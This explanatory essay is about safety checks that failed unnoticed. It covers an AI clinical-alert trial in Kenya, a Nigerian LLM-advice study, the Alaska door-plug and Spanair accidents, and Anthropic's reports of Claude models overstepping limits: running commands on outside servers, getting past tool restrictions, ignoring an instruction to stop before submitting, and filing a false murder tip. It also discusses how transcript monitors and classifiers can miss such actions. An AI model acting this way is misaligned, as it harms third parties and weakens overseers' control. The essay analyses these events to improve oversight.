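The tool looks worse overall only because most of its patients came from the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it is the most likely reason for the reversal in the trial.

The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is quite uncertain. The trial had 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic and two per clinician, which is little data for estimating how clinics and clinicians differ. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

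### Too few failures to detect a modest benefit

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, so it just excludes a halving. They estimate that this range means between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

A standard formula shows how quickly the required number of patients grows as the effect gets smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂,

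patients per group ≈ 1.5 × 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.5 is the trial's allowance for how patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the 2025 study, the rate would drop from 2% to 1.74%. Detecting that drop would take about 128,000 patients in total, roughly 13 times as many as the trial enrolled.

Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms, so the abstract's claim that the assistance "was safe" is a little too strong.

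### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 92% as safe and appropriate, 494 definitely and 424 mostly. They rated another 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The panel then judged whether each clinician's decision to follow the advice or not was clinically justified.

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Decision justified | Decision not justified |
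|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 (19.5%) | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 (57.3%) | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 (23.2%) | 18 | 214 |

The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions (71.6%) unjustified. In 487 of these, the clinician had done part of what the alert advised, so outright refusal was less common.

Alerts often contain several suggestions, which makes it easy to act on one and leave the rest. The alert about the anaemic two-year-old also suggested investigating the cause, for example with iron tests. The clinician added the diagnosis, but the final record listed the same tests as before. If she only has to acknowledge a pop-up, there is no way to tell from it whether she considered each suggestion. Penda could list the suggestions separately and require a decision on each, but that would add work to a large share of visits and could worsen alert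 fatigue.

Penda's repairs and coaching in the 2025 study had roughly halved the share of visits that ended with a red alert from the tool. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, because the researchers wanted to see how it performed in routine care. More coaching might have led clinicians to follow more of the advice.

The 92% also doesn't measure the share of problems the tool caught, because the panel reviewed only visits with a red alert. GPT-4o is far weaker than current models, so a newer model would probably miss fewer problems, but clinicians wouldn't necessarily be more willing to act on its alerts.

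### Why better records may not mean healthier patients

The trial did find better records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. But the trial found no clear improvement in what clinicians did for specific conditions. Among feverish patients, for example, antibiotic use was correct for 61 of 145 with the tool (42%) and 79 of 170 without it (46%). Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

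Ignored alerts probably reduced any benefit to patients. A rough formula shows by how much:

reduction in failures = share that better care could prevent × share of those with a correct alert × share of alerts that clinicians act on.

Suppose that better care could prevent half of all failures and that the tool gives the right alert in half of those cases. If clinicians act on 20% of the alerts, failures fall by 5%. If they act on every alert, failures fall by 25%, but a trial would still need about 32,000 patients to detect that reduction. So ignored alerts may explain why the benefit was small, but a trial of this size might not have produced a clear result even if clinicians had acted on every alert.

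Most of the errors that raters find also seem to do little harm in the short term. In the 2025 study, raters found a treatment error in about half of all visits. In the trial, at nearly the same clinics, treatment failed for about 2% of patients. Even if errors caused all of those failures, about 24 out of 25 visits with an error would not have led to one. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. For example, prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the patient usually recovers anyway.

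Some benefits may also take longer than 14 days to appear, as when treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later. But the trial found no sign that such benefits will follow. Clinicians with the tool started treatment for 23 of 132 patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure (17%), while clinicians without it did so for 36 of 153 (24%), a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial's outcome measure may count some results of good care as failures. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suspect that whether patients seek care elsewhere depends on whether they feel they got the medicine they needed. If so, a tool that reduces needless prescriptions could lead more patients to return to a clinic with the same symptoms, which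 the trial would count as treatment failure.

### Graders who examined the patient

The raters in both Penda studies judged the quality of care from written records, which are also AI Consult's only source of information. If a clinician doesn't notice that a child is breathing too fast, or notices but doesn't write it down, the record can still look consistent and complete. Fewer errors in the records could then mean mainly that the records are more consistent.

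Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested a similar tool in a way that avoids this problem, at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after reading a language model's advice. A physician then examined and treated each patient, and later graded both plans without being told which was revised. The grades cover only about 450 of the patients, mainly because a software error initially put the original plan first every time.

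The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said that the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points after the advice, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

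Academic physicians also graded the plans for 59 of these patients from the written notes. They judged that the share of plans with an error fell from 63% to 48%, while the physicians who had examined the same patients judged that it fell from 93% to 90%. This supports the idea that people who grade from records see more improvement than people who have met the patient, although 59 patients are too few to be sure of the size of the gap.

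Missing information may not be the main reason for the gap, because the academic physicians could also read the examining physician's notes. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics expected these patients to benefit more from the extra care the model recommended than the examining physicians did. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, or the examining physicians may have known better how well more aggressive treatment would work for these patients.

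Laboratory tests provided evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans. After the advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients without malaria, but more urine and anaemia tests for patients without the conditions those tests detect. They missed about as many real cases as before. Patients with anaemia whose health worker had not ordered a test made up 10.0% of patients in the comparison before the advice and 9.8% after it.

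The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Recommendations on tests and prescriptions moved a plan away from the physician's about as often as towards it. These results are much less favourable than those in Kenya, where the panel approved 92% of red alerts. The Nigerian tool commented on every plan instead of interrupting only for serious problems, which may explain part of the difference. A suggestion can also look appropriate to someone reading the record but differ from what a physician would do after examining the patient.

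Abaluck and colleagues also gave the model the symptoms that the physician had noted. This improved its advice, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Fuller notes alone would therefore not bring the advice into line with the physicians' judgement. To find out whether Penda's tool improves care or mainly improves the records, researchers could have a second physician examine a random sample of patients from both groups, as in Kano.

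## Case reports of errors that passed unobserved

A case report, like those on the two deaths at Penda's clinics, follows a single error through each check it passed. It can show how the error got through, which may reveal a gap nobody had thought to test.

A case report can't show how often such errors happen, because people mostly investigate errors that caused harm or attracted attention. Investigators also know the outcome, so every skipped step looks important. An observer on 60 ordinary airline flights found that crews skip many of the same steps on flights that land safely.

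### Four bolts and no record

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off the side of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, as it climbed through about 14,800 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some airlines use for an emergency exit. All 177 people on board survived, eight with minor injuries.

*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2025) reports that all four bolts meant to keep the plug from sliding upwards were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug moved up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until it came free. A routine preflight inspection could not have detected the movement.

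The factory records, messages and photographs show how the bolts went missing:

- **28 July 2023.** Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems closes the plug and records that all four bolts are in place.
- **1 September.** Boeing staff find five faulty rivets beside the plug and open a record of the fault.
- **6 September.** A mechanic and an inspector working for Spirit sign that they have replaced the rivets. Boeing's quality staff find that somebody has only painted over them. Spirit later says that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one.
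- **11 September.** Spirit has declared the rivets acceptable, and Boeing rejects them again.
- **18 September.** Somebody opens the plug, which requires taking out the bolts, so that Spirit can reach the rivets.
- **19 September.** Somebody closes the plug in the early evening. A photograph sent at about 18:39 shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty.
- **20 September.** A Boeing inspector gives the final approval for the job that included the rivets.

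Boeing's checks caught the bad rivets twice because an open record prompted someone to look at them. Opening the plug also required a record, called a removal record, which cancels the earlier approval of the part, lists the steps for putting it back, and specifies who must sign for each step. Nobody created one, so the system did not prompt an inspection of the refitted plug.

The inspector who gave the final approval was responsible for verifying that people had signed for every step of the rivet repair, and they had. She did not look at the aircraft, and by then wall panels covered the plug. The missing bolts left no sign in the paperwork, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. Her review therefore failed the first of the four conditions for a working check.

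On 1 September, factory staff had also used a partial approval stamp that did not clearly define the remaining work. The NTSB thinks that using the stamp correctly might have led somebody to notice the missing bolts, though the plug would still have needed a removal record.

Some of the people involved knew the rule. On 17 September, someone wrote in the factory's message tracker that staff had to write a removal record before removing anything. The next morning, someone wrote there that a mechanic was opening the door. But the tracker was separate from the production records, so tracker entries did not trigger an inspection.

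Opening a plug was also unusual work. The team member with the most experience of it was on leave on both days, and the team leader on duty had never opened one. No one from the door team was at work when the plug was closed. No one who gave evidence said they knew who had opened or closed it, and Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days.

Boeing's instructions for removing parts had a history of compliance problems going back at least ten years, so this was probably not the only removal without a record, though the case can't show how many others there were. Good Morning America reports the NTSB's view that even one properly installed bolt could have kept the plug in place. If so, a crew that refitted one bolt and forgot the other three might never have caused an accident, and there might have been no investigation.

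At NTSB's public hearing in August 2024, Boeing's senior vice president of quality said that engineers were redesigning the plug so that it would not close until it was secure. Flying's *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Failure* lists the redesign of new plugs among NTSB's recommendations, along with changes to aircraft already in service, structured training and better tracking of removed parts. The redesign would be the strongest of these measures because it would work even if nobody wrote a record, whereas training and tracking only make a record more likely.

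### A warning that stayed silent

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid without its flaps and slats extended. These wing surfaces add lift at low speed. The plane stalled just after leaving the ground, and 154 of the 172 people on board died. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots had abandoned an earlier departure because an outside temperature probe was reading too high. They set off again after about an hour's delay.

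The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the investigators' list of what went wrong in the cockpit:

1. After starting the engines, the pilots did not move the lever that extends the flaps and slats.
2. During the same checklist, they did not compare the lever's position with the indicator lights.
3. While taxiing, they left out the checklist item that covered the flaps and slats.
4. Just before take-off, they made a final visual check, but it was not a real check of what the instruments showed.

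The checklists therefore gave the pilots three chances to catch the first error. Each time, they could have seen it from the lever and the lights in front of them. But the same two people made all three checks after the same interruption. If they believed they had already set the flaps, that belief could have spoiled every check.

The last safeguard was the take-off warning, which should sound when a pilot applies take-off power with the flaps in the wrong position. It did not sound, and according to the Aviation Safety Network, investigators could not reliably establish why.

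One possible explanation is that the same fault silenced the warning and heated the temperature probe. The warning works only on the ground, while the probe's heater should work only in the air, and both depend on a relay that registers whether the aircraft is on the ground. A fault in that relay could have turned the heater on and the warning off. If so, the temperature reading that delayed the flight was also a sign that the warning had failed, but nobody recognised it.

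A similar failure had occurred the year before. CIAIAC, Spain's accident investigation commission, describes a crew who took off from Lanzarote with flaps and slats retracted. An open circuit breaker had left the aircraft in flight mode since maintenance the previous night, so the warning did not sound. A white band on the breaker should have made it obvious that it was open, but frequent handling had turned the band grey, and the crew had trouble finding the breaker even when they looked for it.

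### Why a dead alarm looks like a passed check

A take-off warning is silent when the flaps are set, but also when it has stopped working. Crews nearly always set the flaps, so they rarely hear the warning even when it works. A failure can therefore go unnoticed until a crew tries to take off without setting them.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. If an alarm works for L flights on average before it fails, and the aircraft then makes D flights before anyone discovers the failure,

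share of flights with a dead alarm = D / (L + D).

Suppose the alarm fails after 5,000 flights on average and crews forget the flaps once in 100,000 flights. If nobody ever tests the alarm, its failure is discovered only when a crew forgets the flaps, so D is 100,000. The alarm would then be out of order on 95% of flights and would catch only about one in twenty of these errors.

Now suppose the aircraft makes five flights a day and the crew tests the alarm before the first. A failure during the day would affect two later flights on average, so D is 2 and the alarm would be dead on 0.04% of flights. Testing before every flight would miss only failures between the test and take-off. Most of the benefit comes from testing regularly at all, but with only a morning test, the alarm may still fail before an afternoon departure.

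The danger was known long before Madrid. A Northwest Airlines MD-82 crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) page *McDonnell Douglas DC-9* notes that the cockpit recorder picked up no take-off warning. Euroresidentes' *Spanair did not apply routine safety checks on warning systems* says that the manufacturer then advised airlines to test the warning before each flight, and that Spanair did not do so. After Madrid, the FAA's alert *Importance of Standard Operating Procedures* stressed the need for procedures to ensure the warning works.

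A self-test checks only the parts of the system that it exercises. A button that sounds the horn shows that the horn works, but it doesn't detect a relay that wrongly registers the aircraft as airborne. A better test plants an error by creating the condition that the alarm should detect. With the aircraft parked and the flaps up, the pilot briefly pushes the throttles forward and listens for the warning.

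A test that the crew must run is another checklist item, which they can skip after an interruption. An automatic test avoids this problem, as long as its own failure is visible.

Another solution is an "all clear" signal, such as a green light that comes on only when the system has read the flap position and found it correct. If the system fails, the light stays off, and the crew has a reason to ask why. Penda's green tick served a similar purpose. The signal has to come from the check itself, because a light connected only to the power supply would stay green even if the flap sensor were broken.

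Pilots can overlook a missing light more easily than a loud horn, so an all-clear signal works best if the job cannot continue without it. On the nut-welding machine at General Motors, for example, a missing nut stopped the work, and a broken wire would have stopped it too, even with the nut in place. People notice this kind of failure immediately because it stops good work.

### Ten weeks before anyone saw the tip

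The third case involves an AI system acting on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes several such incidents during tests and internal use of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or payment, and got past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

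On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model entered an invented sighting of someone near the scene in the tip form and submitted it.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. A reviewer checking its actions against this incomplete list might have approved the tip, which fits none of the first four items and is "destructive" only on a broad reading. In a separate case, the same model was told to stop before submitting a form and submitted it anyway, so a clearer instruction would not have been enough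 by itself.

The website did stop the tip, marking it as spam and never forwarding it to investigators. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it is hard to know whether the filter would catch another false tip. The spam label also didn't lead anyone to tell Anthropic or the police department that something had gone wrong.

According to the police department's timeline in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them.

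### How Anthropic searched its records

The discovery followed a review that had begun with more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic started reading back through transcripts, the records of what its models did, on 23 July. That was five days after the false tip, but the review covered only cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the search grew:

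| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July, cybersecurity tests | About 141,000 | Three incidents |
| August, transcripts that the first search had missed | A further set | A fourth incident, from January |
| By September, many kinds of test and training | About 481 million | The same four, and no others as severe |

The first search missed a set of transcripts because it did not identify them as involving internet access, so the reviewer never received them and could not detect any break-in they contained. Anthropic found them only while gathering records to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

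The largest search first selected the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed them. A search of this size has to rely on a machine, because a person who spent one minute on each transcript would need about 80 working years. But a Claude model that reviews another Claude model may miss some of the same errors, as the measurements of correlated errors suggest. The search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful test of its sensitivity, but only for incidents of that kind. A search for break-ins could easily miss a false tip submitted through a public form, because submitting one doesn't require breaking into anything.

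Anthropic had also begun to check some actions as they happened. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks whether a model is trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The Philadelphia case had no such immediate check and response, but a classifier for detecting unexpected access would probably have raised no alarm there because the model was supposed to be on the internet.

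A review of what the model was about to send should have caught the tip. The error was fully visible in the text of the form. The case failed the timing condition because nobody looked at the form until ten weeks after someone could have stopped the tip.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic ended the automated process that had sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also cut live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. It stopped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and extended its transcript review to more tests, internal use and training.

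Anthropic also gave its web tools new detectors that block unsafe actions, and they blocked every reported case it tested them on. The developers already knew what those cases looked like, so this is weaker evidence than a test on unfamiliar cases would be. The test of the checklist for radiotherapy plans had the same weakness. A stronger test would use errors planted by people who had not seen the detectors, and would include harmless actions to measure false alarms.

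Anthropic is also fixing or removing training environments that rewarded what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Most of the incidents involved this behaviour. Better training should make it rarer, but cutting internet access is more dependable, because a model without a connection can't submit a form, whatever its reasoning. However, cutting access also prevents Anthropic from observing how its models behave on live websites, where many customers use them.

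### No record, no sound and no reader

In each case, people carried on because nothing told them to stop, although somebody could have seen the error.

| | Door plug | Madrid | False tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was missing | A removal record | A warning sound | A review of the model's actions |
| What seemed normal | Complete paperwork for the rivets | A quiet cockpit | A test with no reported problem |
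| Where the error was visible | The plug, and a photograph of it | The flap lever and lights | The text of the form |
| When it came to light | After 108 days, when the plug came off | Too late to prevent the crash | After 72 days |

A more careful final check would have helped in only one of these cases. The pilots in Madrid could have seen the flap lever if they had really looked. Boeing's inspector was reading documents that didn't mention the bolts, and nobody checked the false tip before it went out.

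An organisation can find some missing checks by comparing two records made separately. At Boeing, the message tracker showed that somebody was opening the plug, but the production system contained no removal record. A program that compared the two could have flagged the mismatch the same morning, soon after the bolts came out. The program would have missed the problem if nobody had mentioned the plug in the tracker, so a plug that can't close without its bolts is safer.

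Missing reviews should be easier to find for an AI system's work than for a mechanic's. A mechanic has to stop work to write a removal record, but software can automatically log every action a model takes. The company can then count the transcripts that nobody has reviewed. It can also hold back certain actions, such as sending a form to the police, until a check returns an explicit approval, so that the form stays unsent if the checker fails.
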